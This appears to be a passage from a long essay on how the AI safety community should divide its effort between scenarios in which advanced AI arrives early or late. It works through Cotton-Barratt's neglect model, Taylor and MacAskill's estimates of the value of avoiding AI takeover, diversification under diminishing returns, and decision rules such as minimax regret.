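Cotton-Barratt applied the 1/r result to two scenarios. In S, people first have to deal with AI at roughly the human level within 20 years. In L, they have to do so 20 to 70 years from now. He left out later arrival because he thought present work mattered less in that case. For each scenario X he defined four quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p(X) | The probability that the scenario comes about |
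| n(X) | The relevance of work done now, which is lower when people cannot foresee what will be useful |
| r(X) | The total effort on the problem before arrival, past and future, weighted by its relevance |
| h(X) | The effort that people have already made |

#### When work today does not affect later work

The simplest case is direct work that neither attracts nor displaces any other work. A unit of it raises the chance of success in proportion to n(X)/r(X), so the value of work on early arrival relative to work on late arrival is

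v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute supplied the inputs. In their median answers, early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, present work was 1.5 times as relevant to early arrival as to late arrival, and total effort would be 10 times as large if the technology arrived late. Multiplying these gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so a unit of direct work aimed at early arrival was worth about three times as much as one aimed at late arrival.

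#### When work today multiplies later work

Cotton-Barratt thought it questionable to assume that present work has no effect on future work. He therefore also modelled the opposite extreme, in which the total work done on each problem grows exponentially because existing work attracts more. In this model, raising today's total by 1% makes it 1% higher at every later date. Since the chance of success depends on the logarithm of the total, that 1% increases the chance by the same amount whenever the technology arrives.

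Late arrival then no longer reduces the value of work done today. What counts is how large a percentage increase one unit makes, and that depends on the work people have already done:

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

The median estimate of h(L)/h(S) was 3, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66. On this model, work on late arrival was worth about one and a half times as much as work on early arrival. Cotton-Barratt considered the assumption of unlimited, self-driven growth unrealistic and thought it favoured work on late arrival. He expected the truth to lie between the two models.

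#### How firm the inputs were

Eight people estimated the ratio of probabilities after a discussion. Five estimated each of the other ratios without one.

| Ratio | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| p(S)/p(L) | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
| n(S)/n(L) | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
| r(L)/r(S) | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |
| h(L)/h(S) | 3 | 1 to 10 |

Multiplying all the lowest answers in the direct-work model gives 0.12, and multiplying all the highest gives 153. No single person may have held either combination, but the range is wide enough that a result of 3.3 is only weak evidence. Cotton-Barratt warned that using a different person's estimates might reverse the conclusion.

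The result depends as much on the shape of the returns as on the inputs. If returns grow with the square root of effort, the effort ratio of 10 counts as only 3.2, and the direct-work result falls from 3.3 to about 1.0, meaning direct work achieves about as much whether the technology arrives early or late.

Uncertainty about later effort has a similar effect. Cotton-Barratt notes that the model needs the average of 1/r, not 1 divided by the average of r. Suppose that r, the total effort before a late arrival as a multiple of the early amount, is equally likely to be 2 or 18. The average of r is 10, but the average of 1/2 and 1/18 is 1/3.6, so the model should use 3.6 instead of 10. The direct-work result is then about 1.2. Much of the value of work on late arrival comes from the possibility that the world will keep neglecting the problem.

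He concluded that neither scenario makes work several orders of magnitude more valuable than the other does, so an unusually good opportunity in one is often better than a typical opportunity in the other. He thought the models weakly supported more work on early arrival, and that people working on late arrival should put much of their effort into attracting others.

### The same comparison with current forecasts

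Cotton-Barratt's early scenario ran until 2035, and his late scenario from 2035 to 2085. On Ord's distribution, with constant hazards between his published points, each period now has a probability of about 0.4, so early arrival is about as likely as late arrival, instead of 0.22 times as likely. With the other medians unchanged, the direct-work model would favour early arrival by about 15 to 1 and the growth model by about 3 to 1. But the other medians are out of date too. Researchers have done a great deal of work on present-day AI since 2015, which has probably reduced h(L)/h(S), and less than half of the early period remains.

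It is more useful to choose new periods. On Ord's distribution, the technology has a probability of 0.2 of arriving within 5 years and 0.3 of arriving between years 5 and 12. If present work is equally relevant to both, direct work on the two is worth the same when

0.2/0.3 × r(L)/r(S) = 1

so the break-even point is a later period with 1.5 times the total effort. If it will see more effort than that, the extra year should go to early arrival. The same calculation for other cases gives:

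| Arrival within 5 years, compared with | Break-even effort ratio (Ord) | Break-even effort ratio (Kokotajlo) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival between years 5 and 12 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Arrival after year 12 | 2.5 | 0.4 |

Kokotajlo's earlier probability distribution makes arrival within five years so likely that direct work should favour that scenario even if later scenarios received no extra effort.

Ord's break-even points are also low. The midpoints of the two periods, 2.5 and 8.5 years from now, are six years apart. If the total work ever done on AI safety grows by 21% a year, like the number of technical staff, it will roughly triple in those six years. Direct work on early arrival would then be worth about twice as much as direct work on arrival between years 5 and 12. Work on the later period would be worth more only if the total grew by less than 7% a year.

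The calculation is weaker than it looks because r includes only relevant effort. If most of the field is preparing for AI to arrive within a few years, much of its work may be out of date in ten years, and a count of researchers would then overstate the relevant effort in the later period. With square-root returns, tripling the effort would reduce leverage by a factor of only 1.7, and the advantage of early arrival would shrink to about 15%.

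The policy researcher can now include leverage in her choice between the reporting rules and the book. Suppose that either would do three times as much good if the technology arrives within five years, but the book will not be ready by then. On Ord's distribution, the rules have a 0.17 probability of being in time for an early arrival and a 0.8 probability of being in time for a later one, so they are worth 3 × 0.17 + 0.8 = 1.31. The book must therefore be worth 1.31/0.8, or about 1.6 times as much as the rules, up from 1.2 times under the basic rule. On Kokotajlo's distribution, the requirement rises from 2 times to 4. If she thinks the book would do three times as much good as the rules, she should still write it on Ord's forecast, but on Kokotajlo's she should now draft the rules.

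Her answer also depends on what the book is for. If it would mainly bring new people into the field, the growth model describes it better, and the book's leverage would not fall in the same way if the technology arrived late.

### What a success is worth

Both of Cotton-Barratt's models treat averting a catastrophe as equally valuable whenever the technology arrives. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill question this. They compare three scenarios, in which companies fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and they write the value of the future as

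value = Q × V

where Q is the chance of avoiding a takeover by AI, and V is how good the future will be if there is no takeover. The forum version of their note, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, fixes the scale, with 0 for the future after a takeover and 1 for the best achievable future.

People can raise either Q, the chance of avoiding a takeover, or V, the value of the future if a takeover is avoided. Work to prevent a takeover adds ΔQ × V, so it is worth more in scenarios where the future would go well without one. Work to raise V, for instance by making it harder for a small group to seize power with the help of AI, adds Q × ΔV, so it is worth more in scenarios where humanity is likely to stay in control. The argument from neglect concerns only ΔQ.

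#### Their estimates of V

Taylor and MacAskill each estimated V by multiplying the probabilities they assigned to four conditions for a future close to the best one. In each cell below, Taylor's figure comes first and MacAskill's second.

| Condition | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No group of fewer than 20 people controls almost everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a great war or an engineered pandemic | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
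| Enough people with good enough values have power | 57% / 16.0% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| People reflect well on their values and bargain successfully with those who disagree | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| Published estimate of V | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

Each probability assumes no takeover and that the conditions above it hold. Both authors find the highest value in 2035. If AI research is automated by 2027, a rapid and confused transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. If the United States is dominant, Taylor puts the risk of a coup there at 22% for 2027 and 10% for 2035. By 2045 the main worry is that China will lead. MacAskill gives the United States a 95% chance of winning the race in the earliest scenario and 50% in the latest, and he thinks extreme concentration of power is much more likely under Chinese leadership.

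On Taylor's figures, V is 0.27/0.21 = 1.29 times as high in 2035 as in 2027. Leaving aside how likely each scenario is, a person trying to prevent takeover should therefore aim at 2027 only if she could reduce the risk by at least 29% more in that scenario. For example, if she could reduce it by one percentage point in 2035, she would need to reduce it by at least 1.29 points in 2027. On MacAskill's figures, the threshold is 54%.

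MacAskill's figures for V are about a fifth to a third of Taylor's, mainly because he thinks good enough values are much rarer. That disagreement does not affect the choice between dates, which depends only on ratios.

#### How far to trust them

The ratios depend mainly on the least certain rows of the table. If only the first two conditions counted, V would be 4% higher in 2035 than in 2027 on Taylor's figures, and 6% higher on MacAskill's. The rest of the increase comes from judgements about people's values and ability to reflect. Taylor calls her numbers in those rows "illegible guesses", and MacAskill says he is particularly unsure about reflection.

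Taylor's four figures for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not the published 0.14. Using 0.16, preventing takeover is worth about 1.75 times as much in 2035 as in 2045, instead of the published 1.93. The order of her three scenarios stays the same.

The two authors make no strong claims for the estimates. They had expected V to be highest in the longest scenario, and they say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have given the shortest scenario the highest V. They care more about showing that planners have to consider V.

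#### Different advice for researchers and funders

Even at face value, the thresholds are low compared with the effect of neglect. At 21% a year, the total work on AI safety would grow 4.6-fold between 2027 and 2035. If returns are logarithmic and nothing else differs, direct work could then reduce the risk 4.6 times as much in the 2027 scenario as in the 2035 one, well above the required 1.29 or 1.54 times. The field would have to grow by less than about 3% to 6% a year for 2035 to be the better target.

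This fits Forethought's advice that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start direct work immediately should focus on the shorter scenarios. Starting immediately is important because by November 2026 the 2027 scenario had little more than a year left. A project that takes two years to produce results has no leverage in that scenario, however few people are working on the problem.

Taylor and MacAskill think funders should favour scenarios in which the technology arrives closer to 2035. New organisations take time to hire and train people, so funders would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars effectively before 2027. A slower transition might also let funders hire large numbers of AI workers that humans can still control, and these would be much easier to scale up than human staff.

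Money can also grow before it is spent. Effective altruism is a movement that pays for much of this work, and the forum version estimates that the funds committed to it grew by about 24% a year, excluding the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Over eight years, a fund growing at that rate would become 5.6 times as large, which would more than offset the 4.6-fold loss of leverage per dollar. At 15%, it would become only 3.1 times as large. The thresholds for V matter more for money than for researchers, because the other effects nearly cancel. At 15% growth, early spending would achieve about 16% more than later spending on Taylor's figures and about 3% less on MacAskill's.

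The same is true of work that attracts more work. In Cotton-Barratt's growth model, a 1% increase in the field has the same effect on the chance of success whatever the arrival date. If the two scenarios are equally likely and people have done equal amounts of work on each, the higher value of V in 2035 would favor work on that scenario.

#### Improving the future without a takeover

For work that raises V, the two authors tentatively recommend focusing on scenarios where the technology arrives late, such as in 2045. They think Q will be higher then, because more people will have worked on preventing takeover and a slower transition will give institutions more warning. For example, if Q were 60% in an early scenario and 80% in a late one, the same improvement in V would achieve a third more in the late one.

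But it is unclear whether people could improve V by as much in 2045. Researchers would understand the problem better and have more resources, but they would probably have less influence over the leading projects. Many people in AI safety now work at the leading companies or collaborate with them, and they would lose much of that access if governments took control of development or the lead passed to China. If their influence fell by more than a quarter, the loss would outweigh the gain from Q rising from 60% to 80%.

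One argument for a higher Q if AI arrives early is that today's systems learn from human writing and acquire a detailed understanding of human values, which may make them easier to train safely than the systems that replace them. Taylor and MacAskill find this the most convincing objection to their view of Q, but still think AI takeover is less likely if AI arrives later.

### Can people predict what will be useful?

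Work may also be more relevant if the technology arrives early, an effect Cotton-Barratt represents with the relevance ratio n(S)/n(L). Levin credits Greenblatt with the argument that if AI transforms the world soon, people can probably already name the companies, countries, political leaders and techniques involved. Large language models did not exist nine years before Ord wrote *Broad Timelines*. He suggests that by 2035, today's leading companies might have collapsed, China might have overtaken the United States in chips, and high unemployment might have transformed the politics of AI.

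The median answer in 2015 was that present work is 1.5 times as relevant to early arrival as to late arrival. If that is right, the two periods on Ord's distribution tie even if both receive the same total effort, and any growth in the field would favour work on early arrival.

Some work loses relevance faster than other work. A method for monitoring one company's current models may be useless in ten years, but a law requiring companies to report serious accidents could still be useful even if all of today's companies had disappeared. Because the distant future is harder to predict, people planning for late arrival have a reason to choose work that depends less on current circumstances. This uncertainty is a reason to plan for early arrival instead only if they have no such work to do.

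### Careers that are still rising

Delaney's *What timelines to act on* discusses neglect and predictability, and also gives several reasons to act on longer timelines, including that many people in the field are junior and will have far more influence later.

Under the 1/r result, a person's effect on the chance of success is proportional to her own useful output divided by the total effort. If both total effort and her yearly output grow by 21% a year, a year of her work has the same effect in 2035 as in 2027. Someone at the peak of her career has no such growth in output, so a year of her work has less effect as the field grows. A student's output might grow faster than the field, in which case a year of her work would have more effect if the technology arrives late.

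Delaney therefore thinks that staff at leading AI companies and people in key government posts should concentrate on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all agree on the probabilities. Politics can also affect which timelines a person should concentrate on. If the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to accept proposals for AI regulation, people who work on US regulation may have more leverage if the technology arrives after that administration leaves office, though this would not apply to people who work inside a company.

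### Does danger increase leverage?

Delaney gives one argument for focusing on early arrival and one for focusing on late arrival, depending on how likely catastrophe is. If catastrophe is unlikely overall, most of the danger probably lies in unusually early arrival, so people can avert the most harm by preparing for that case. If catastrophe is very likely, the few futures that turn out well probably have late arrival, and people should try to improve their chances in that case.

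Both arguments follow from an S-shaped curve relating preparation to the chance of a good outcome. On the standard logistic curve, a small amount of extra preparation raises a chance of success q in proportion to q × (1 − q), which is greatest at 50%:

| Outlook | Chance of success if early | Chance of success if late | Where extra preparation does more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 50% | 95% | Early, by about 5 to 1 |
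| Pessimistic | 5% | 50% | Late, by about 5 to 1 |

The percentages are illustrative, but a factor of five is larger than the effect of six years' growth in the field. So two people with the same timelines can disagree about leverage if they disagree about how hard it is to make AI safe. Cotton-Barratt avoids this disagreement by spreading probability evenly over the logarithm of difficulty, which assumes almost no knowledge of how hard the problem is. The 1/r formula therefore needs adjusting for anyone who is confident that the problem is easy, or that it is nearly hopeless in the time available.

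Delaney thinks the reasons for acting on shorter timelines are somewhat stronger and suggests planning for about the 30th percentile of the distribution, which is roughly 2033 on Ord's figures and 2029 on Kokotajlo's. This rule may help someone who has to name a single date, but Delaney calls it very simplistic and accepts that, in theory, people should weight an action's effects in each scenario by how likely that scenario is. A reader of the post suggested a table with specific projects in the rows, arrival periods in the columns and a rough estimate of leverage in each cell. The policy researcher could then give her reporting rules and her book different multipliers, which suits her problem better than moving the arrival date forward for both.

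## Why divide effort instead of backing the single best option?

A planner who has estimated the probability and leverage of each scenario could put everything into the option with the highest expected value. For one person this is often right. A first-year student posted a simple example on an internet forum, in which someone can either go straight into technical AI safety research or stay at university, build deeper skills and perhaps help the field to grow. The payoffs are invented:

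| | Early arrival | Later arrival | Expected value at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick work | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Slow investment | 0 | 50 | 25 |

If the probability of early arrival is p, quick work is worth 5p + 2(1 − p) and slow investment is worth 50(1 − p). The two are equal when 5p = 48(1 − p), which gives p = 48/53, or about 91%. Even if early arrival is 80% likely, slow investment is the better choice, because it is worth 10 and quick work is worth 4.4.

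This result depends heavily on the figure of 50. If slow investment is worth X when arrival is later, the switch comes at p = (X − 2)/(X + 3):

| Slow payoff if arrival is later | Quick work is better above |
|---|---|
| 7 | 50% |
| 10 | 62% |
| 20 | 78% |
| 50 | 91% |

In 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Ord says it is not that uncommon for a long project to have ten times the impact of someone's short-term options. In this example, that would mean a payoff of 20. His examples are Giving What We Can and the field of AI governance, which was very new ten years ago. Both are famous successes, and a student choosing today has to count the failures too. If slow investment pays 50 when it succeeds but succeeds only one time in five, X is 10. On Kokotajlo's earlier distribution, with about a 55% chance of arrival within five years, its expected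 payoff would then be 4.5, only a little above the 3.65 from near-term work.

The student would not gain by dividing her time. At even odds, spending half her time on each option is worth 14.25, compared with 25 for spending all of it on slow investment. With fixed payoffs, every hour she moves from slow investment to quick work loses the same amount. In practice she would probably do worse than 14.25, because half a degree is usually worth less than half as much as a whole one.

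### Diminishing returns

A large group faces a different problem, because its own work changes how much the next unit of work can achieve. It should keep moving effort to wherever one more unit does the most expected good, until no move would help. At that point, the last unit of effort does the same expected good in every scenario that receives any effort.

To write this equal-marginal-value rule as a formula, let xᵢ be the effort that the group puts into scenario i, and let fᵢ(xᵢ) be the good this effort does if the scenario comes about. At the best division,

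p₁ × f₁′(x₁) = p₂ × f₂′(x₂) = …

for every scenario that receives effort, where f′ is the good done by one more unit. A scenario receives nothing if even its first unit would do less good than this.

To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a group has 100 units of effort to divide between three scenarios, and success is equally valuable in each. Suppose also that returns are logarithmic, as they roughly are when nobody knows how hard the problem is. Then the value of one more unit of effort on a scenario is proportional to the scenario's probability divided by the total effort on it.

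| Scenario | Probability | Effort from other people | Value of the first extra unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.2 | 10 | 0.020 |
| Middle | 0.4 | 60 | 0.0067 |
| Late | 0.4 | 200 | 0.002 |

The group should start with the early scenario, where its first unit of effort does three times as much good as in the middle one. Its first 20 units raise total effort on early arrival from 10 to 30. The next unit there is then worth 0.2/30 = 0.0067, the same as a first unit in the middle scenario. From then on the group should work on both, keeping total effort on the middle scenario at twice the total on the early one, because the middle scenario is twice as likely.

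The group puts 46.7 of its 100 units into the early scenario and 53.3 into the middle one, bringing their totals to 56.7 and 113.3. The last unit in each is worth 0.0035. The late scenario gets nothing despite its 40% probability, because a first unit there is worth only 0.002. The group would need more than 230 units before direct work on late arrival was worth starting.

Growth work, meaning training and recruitment, can change this. Suppose that a unit of it today adds five units of effort by the time of a late arrival. The first unit is then worth 5 × 0.4/200 = 0.01, more than a first unit in the middle scenario, and the best division becomes 32 early, 24 middle and 44 late. A multiplier of about 1.8 would be enough to justify putting some effort into growth work. The number of technical staff in AI safety has recently grown by 21% a year, and a field growing at that rate becomes five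 times as large in about eight and a half years. But the group can count that multiplier only if its recruits would not have joined anyway and if they attract others at the same rate.

The next table compares other ways of dividing the 100 units. The scores show how much each one raises the expected chance of success, with the best mixture in each column set to 100.

| Early / middle / late | Direct work only | With growth work for late arrival |
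|---|---|---|
| Best mixture | 100 | 100 |
| Equal thirds | 88 | 99 |
| 20 / 40 / 40, in line with the probabilities | 83 | 98 |
| Everything early | 80 | 67 |
| Everything middle | 65 | 55 |
| Everything late | 27 | 70 |

A rough mixture does nearly as well as the exact one, especially when growth work is available. This is reassuring, because nobody knows the inputs well enough to calculate a figure as precise as 46.7. Putting all the effort into one option loses between a fifth and almost three quarters of the achievable value.

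The case for a mixture is weaker if returns diminish more slowly. With square-root returns, which may suit a young field better, the best division of direct work is 24 units for early arrival and 76 for middle arrival. The share for early arrival is then only a little larger than its probability. If growth work also multiplies late effort by five, all 100 units should go into growth work. Groups that agree on every probability can therefore have good reason to divide their effort quite differently if they disagree about how quickly returns diminish.

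### Specialists in a diversified community

One person's work barely changes these totals, so diminishing returns give the policy researcher no reason to divide her own time, even though they are a reason for the whole community to diversify. If she has a single unit to give, she should give all of it to early arrival, where its value is 0.020, compared with 0.0067 and 0.002 elsewhere.

But if 100 people all made this calculation separately, they would all choose to work on early arrival and together score 80. Each person's estimate of other people's effort therefore has to include those who are choosing at the same time. Once the community has reached the best division, another unit of effort does equal good in the early and middle scenarios, so people can choose between them based on personal fit. Direct work on late arrival would still be worth less, but someone who is more than 1.8 times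 as productive at it should do it anyway.

Specialising also lets people use their different strengths. Suppose that in a year the policy researcher can do one unit of work for early arrival or three for the middle scenario, while a colleague can do one unit of either. If both divide their time equally between the two scenarios, they produce one early unit and two middle units. If the colleague works only on early arrival and the researcher only on the middle scenario, they produce one early unit and three middle units.

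Fit also includes motivation, which matters more for a five-year project than for a five-week one, and progress already made. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord says he thinks a plan that gives someone a 50% chance of reaching a senior government post on AI by 2035 is very reasonable. He adds that a person who has already spent a year on such a path may have an unusually good chance of succeeding. He also would not want Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer working on a safer alternative to current AI systems, to drop a credible long-term plan and look for something quicker.

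An individual can't divide some choices. In *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (2009), the economist Charles Manski imagines a fatal disease, x-pox, that infects everyone in a community. Doctors know that one of two treatments works, but not which, and taking both is fatal, so each patient must take just one and will either live or die. A health agency can give each treatment to half the community, which guarantees that half survive. Likewise, a graduate can't work full-time in policy throughout 2027 and 2028 while also doing a full-time master's degree, but a funder supporting 100 graduates can pay for some to do each.

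Ord's volcano example also shows how a community can prepare for several possible dates. If experts disagree about whether the volcano will erupt within a year or in ten years or more, the town needs both an evacuation plan for an early eruption and earthworks to divert the lava from a later one. Different people can work on each.

### Work that helps at more than one date

So far we have assumed that each unit of work helps in only one scenario. Ryan Greenblatt, the AI safety researcher whose forecasts Levin used, rejects this assumption. In a reply to Ord quoted by 80,000 Hours, he argues that most people should focus on early arrival, partly because such work usually transfers well to scenarios where the technology arrives later and rarely does much harm in them.

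Even modest transfer changes the illustration a lot. Suppose that a fraction of each unit of work aimed at one scenario also counts towards every later scenario, while work aimed at a later scenario comes too late to help in an earlier one.

| Fraction that carries over | Early / middle / late, direct work only |
|---|---|
| None | 47 / 53 / 0 |
| A quarter | 64 / 36 / 0 |
| A half | 100 / 0 / 0 |

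If half of early work carries over to later dates, Greenblatt is right about direct work. A team can prepare for both dates by working on the nearer one, because a method for monitoring AI systems built for 2028 may still form part of the method people use in 2035. But growth work still merits a share if it still multiplies late effort by five. The best division is then about 69% of effort for an early arrival, none for a middle one and 31% for a late one.

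Ord agrees with nearly all of Greenblatt's points but denies that they apply to everyone. An AI safety theorist may have little useful work to do if the arrival date is distant, while an official working her way up a ministry has a clear series of steps to take. The illustration supports him to the extent that slow work builds something quick work does not, such as seniority or a larger field. Neither he nor Greenblatt gives evidence of how much work carries over, and the best plan would be quite different if a quarter of it did than if half did.

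### Aversion to risk

People also divide their effort to avoid ending up with nothing. If only one of two treatments for x-pox works, and each is equally likely to be the one, then on average half the community survives however the agency divides the treatments, so diminishing returns give it no reason to split them. Giving each treatment to half the community guarantees that half will die, while giving everyone the same treatment carries an even chance of losing everyone or no one. Manski thinks one can reasonably argue for either.

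Economists represent risk aversion by giving each further unit of a good outcome less weight than the one before. If a group of students faces the payoffs in the forum example, judges each result by its logarithm, and considers early and later arrival equally likely, 48% of them should choose slow investment. The group then achieves 2.6 if arrival is early and 25 if it is later, for an average of 13.8. The average would be 25 if they all chose slow investment, so dividing the group gives up almost half of the expected good in exchange for protection against early arrival.

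Accepting a lower average return in exchange for less risk is sensible for someone living off the returns, but it is harder to defend when the aim is to benefit other people. If the aim is to avoid a catastrophe that either happens or doesn't, the best plan is the one that makes it least likely, however averse to risk the planner is. Even where outcomes vary by degree, one person contributes very little to the total, so risk aversion gives her little reason to spread her effort. Concern about bad outcomes might lead her to give more weight to whichever scenario is worse for the world, but that is a reason to choose work suited to that scenario rather than to divide her time.

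### Doubt about the probabilities

A planner may also doubt that she has a usable probability. If she is unsure whether the chance of early arrival is 20% or 60%, and finds both equally credible, she can average them to 40% and calculate expected value as before. If she has no credible way to weight the possibilities, she cannot take that average. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, uses Daniel Ellsberg's term "ambiguity" for this situation and compares decision rules that don't require a probability.

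Applied to the student's payoffs, the rules lead to very different choices:

| Rule | If one person must choose | If a group can divide its effort |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value, at even odds | Slow | 100% slow |
| Maximin | Quick | 6% slow |
| Minimax regret | Slow | 91% slow |
| Robust decision making, with the ranges below | Slow | About 63% slow |

Under maximin, the planner chooses the option whose worst result is best. Quick work achieves at least 2 and slow investment may achieve nothing, so she chooses quick work. A group can do better by putting 6% of its effort into slow investment and the rest into quick work, which guarantees at least 4.7 no matter when the technology arrives. But this split gives up nearly all of the 50 that slow investment could achieve.

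Under minimax regret, a decision-maker calculates each option's regret in every scenario, which is the difference between its result and the best result she could have achieved in that scenario. She then chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest.

| | Regret if early | Regret if later | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick work | 0 | 48 | 48 |
| Slow investment | 5 | 0 | 5 |

If a group puts a share s of its effort into slow investment, its regret is 5s if the technology arrives early and 48(1 − s) if it arrives later. The larger of these regrets is smallest when the two are equal, at s = 48/53, or about 91%. This is also the probability of early arrival above which quick work has the higher expected value, because both figures depend only on the relative size of the two possible mistakes.

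Manski prefers minimax regret to maximin because a choice with a small maximum regret is close to the best available choice in every scenario. He also proves that a planner who minimizes maximum regret without knowing which of two treatments is better will always give each treatment to part of the population. According to its abstract, *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity* (Manski 2009) extends this result to a large class of planning problems. So a community that distrusts its own probabilities has a reason to diversify even without diminishing returns.

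Another approach, robust decision making, is to test each plan under many assumptions and look for one that does acceptably well in all of them. Suppose the student thinks the probability of early arrival could plausibly be 20%, 50% or 80%, and the slow payoff either 10 or 50. In each of these six cases, she can compare a plan's expected value with that of the best plan for that case.

| Share of effort on slow investment | Lowest share of the best expected value in any case | Case in which this happens |
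|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 20% chance of early arrival, slow payoff of 50 |
| Half | 53% | 20% chance of early arrival, slow payoff of 50 |
| Two thirds | 64% | 80% chance of early arrival, slow payoff of 10 |
| All | 45% | 80% chance of early arrival, slow payoff of 10 |

The student gets the best worst case, about 66%, by putting 63% of her effort into slow investment. Slow investment does worse than quick work in only one of the six cases, when early arrival is likely and the slow payoff is small, so it is worth asking people who took the slow path how much they achieved. The answer depends on the ranges she tests, however, and other ranges could make quick work look much better.

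The simplest response to uncertainty is to divide effort equally. *Even Allocation Strategy under High Model Ambiguity*, a summary of work by Georg Pflug, Alois Pichler and David Wozabal, reports that an equal split nearly maximises the worst-case expected value when uncertainty about the options is large and similar for all of them. Doing nothing counts as one of the options and gets only an equal share, so great uncertainty doesn't justify doing nothing. The condition that uncertainty is similar across options probably fails for AI, because people can judge what a year of drafting rules will achieve far better than what a new field will achieve by 2040.

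Dividing effort can also reduce uncertainty over time. Manski points out that if x-pox came in two waves, doctors could treat patients in the first wave in different ways and use the results to decide how to treat the second. Funders who support both near-term and long-term work can likewise learn what each achieves, though the results won't show when the technology will arrive.

### Should planners try to minimise regret?

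Ord thinks regret already has too much influence. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he imagines spending three and a half years on another book, only for AI to transform the world while the publisher is typesetting it. He would feel he had made a terrible mistake. He suspects that many people avoid slow projects for fear of feeling like a "chump", even when those projects have higher expected value, and he says no textbook on rationality tells us to make decisions that way.

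The best reply is that Manski's rule defines regret as the distance from the best achievable result, not as this feeling, and it counts both mistakes. An author who avoids the book because it might come too late is thinking only about early arrival. If the technology arrives in 2045, she will have missed the chance to write it, even if that hurts less than losing a finished manuscript would have. In the student's example, minimax regret leads to slow investment, which people who fear being a chump would avoid.

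The same holds for the policy researcher. Suppose her reporting rules are worth 1 whenever the technology arrives, and her book is worth nothing if arrival is early and 3 if it is later. Her regret is at most 1 if she writes the book and at most 2 if she drafts the rules, so under minimax regret she should write the book. The same is true whenever the book would be worth more than twice as much as the rules if arrival is later.

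The rule's main weakness is that this threshold applies however likely early arrival is. Someone who was 95% sure of arrival next year would still have to start the book. Minimax regret can also depend on options that nobody chooses. Suppose the student discovers a third option, worth 52 if arrival is early and nothing if it is later. Her largest regret would be 50 for the new option, 52 for slow investment and 48 for quick work. She would switch from slow investment to quick work because of an option she rejects.

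Ord's advice to maximise expected value is therefore better for someone with a reasonable distribution over arrival dates, even a very broad one. Minimax regret is still a useful check, because the planner has to write down what she would lose by being wrong in either direction. It is better suited to uncertainty about payoffs such as the 50, which are often little more than guesses, than to uncertainty about arrival dates, for which there is some evidence.

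### Where hedging becomes betting

In Forethought, Ord describes hedging as giving early arrival somewhat more effort than its probability alone would warrant, because people would be least prepared for it. He warns that hedging can turn into betting on early arrival, but does not say when. Under the equal-marginal-value rule, this happens once another unit of effort would do more good in a different scenario than in the early one.

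In the illustration with direct work only, the group is still hedging when it gives 47% of its effort to a scenario with a 20% probability. It would be betting if it gave 80 units to early arrival and 20 to the middle scenario, because its last unit on early arrival would be worth 0.0022, less than the 0.005 that another unit would be worth in the middle scenario.

The group can also work out how probable early arrival must be to justify its plan. If the remaining probability is divided equally between the middle and late scenarios, putting 80 of its 100 units into early arrival is right only if early arrival has a probability of 36%. Putting in all 100 requires at least 48%, or 58% if growth work would multiply late effort by five. Kokotajlo's figure of about 55% for arrival within five years meets the first of these two thresholds but not the second. Putting everything into early arrival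 could therefore be reasonable for someone who shares his forecast but reckless for someone who shares Ord's.

This test applies to the community's total effort. One person who works only on early arrival may be filling a gap others have left. Ord recommends that governments, civil society and academics hedge more, and in the 80,000 Hours interview he says neglecting early arrival is the bigger mistake. He thinks people who already work on AI risk are hedging strongly and may have begun to bet, but he is not sure because it is hard to see all of their work.

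Some preparations for early arrival do harm if it comes late, so it takes less effort on them to turn a hedge into a bet. Ord worries about people who compromise their principles to please the current US administration or whichever AI company is ahead, when others may be in charge by the time it matters. Confident predictions can also discredit the people who make them if the technology doesn't arrive by the year they named. If a campaign does 5 units of good when arrival is early and 2 units of harm when it is late, it is worth running only if the probability of early arrival is above 2/7, or about 29%. At Ord's 20%, it would do more harm than good on average.

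## Which work should start now, and which can wait?

A group that has divided its effort between early and late arrival still has to decide what to do this year. Some work for late arrival can wait until the 2030s without harm, and some will come too late unless it starts now. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord (2014) asked how the value of an hour's work depends on when someone does it. He focused on risks that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, with AI as his main example, and described five effects.

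### Ord's five effects

Only one of the five, which Ord calls nearsightedness, favours waiting. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Someone might spend ten years making self-improving AI safer, then learn that regulation would have done more good, or that ordinary AI researchers were going to do the same work anyway. They would have achieved more by waiting until they could tell which work was needed.

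Course setting is more valuable when done early. If a movement is training specialists in one risk when it needs generalists, every year of delay adds more people with the wrong training, so an hour spent finding the mistake is worth more in the first year than in the tenth. Self-improvement is also more valuable early, because a skill is useful for as long as its owner keeps using it. A degree may improve forty years of work if earned at 22, but perhaps only fifteen if earned at 50. Ord also counts political influence, and anything that makes an organisation less likely to collapse, as self-improvement.

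Growth means using labour now to have more of it later. Money that earns a few per cent above inflation buys twice as much labour after two or three decades. Ord thought an early hour of movement building could well produce a hundred later hours, but only until the people who are easiest to interest have joined. He also warned that fast growth can change a movement's values.

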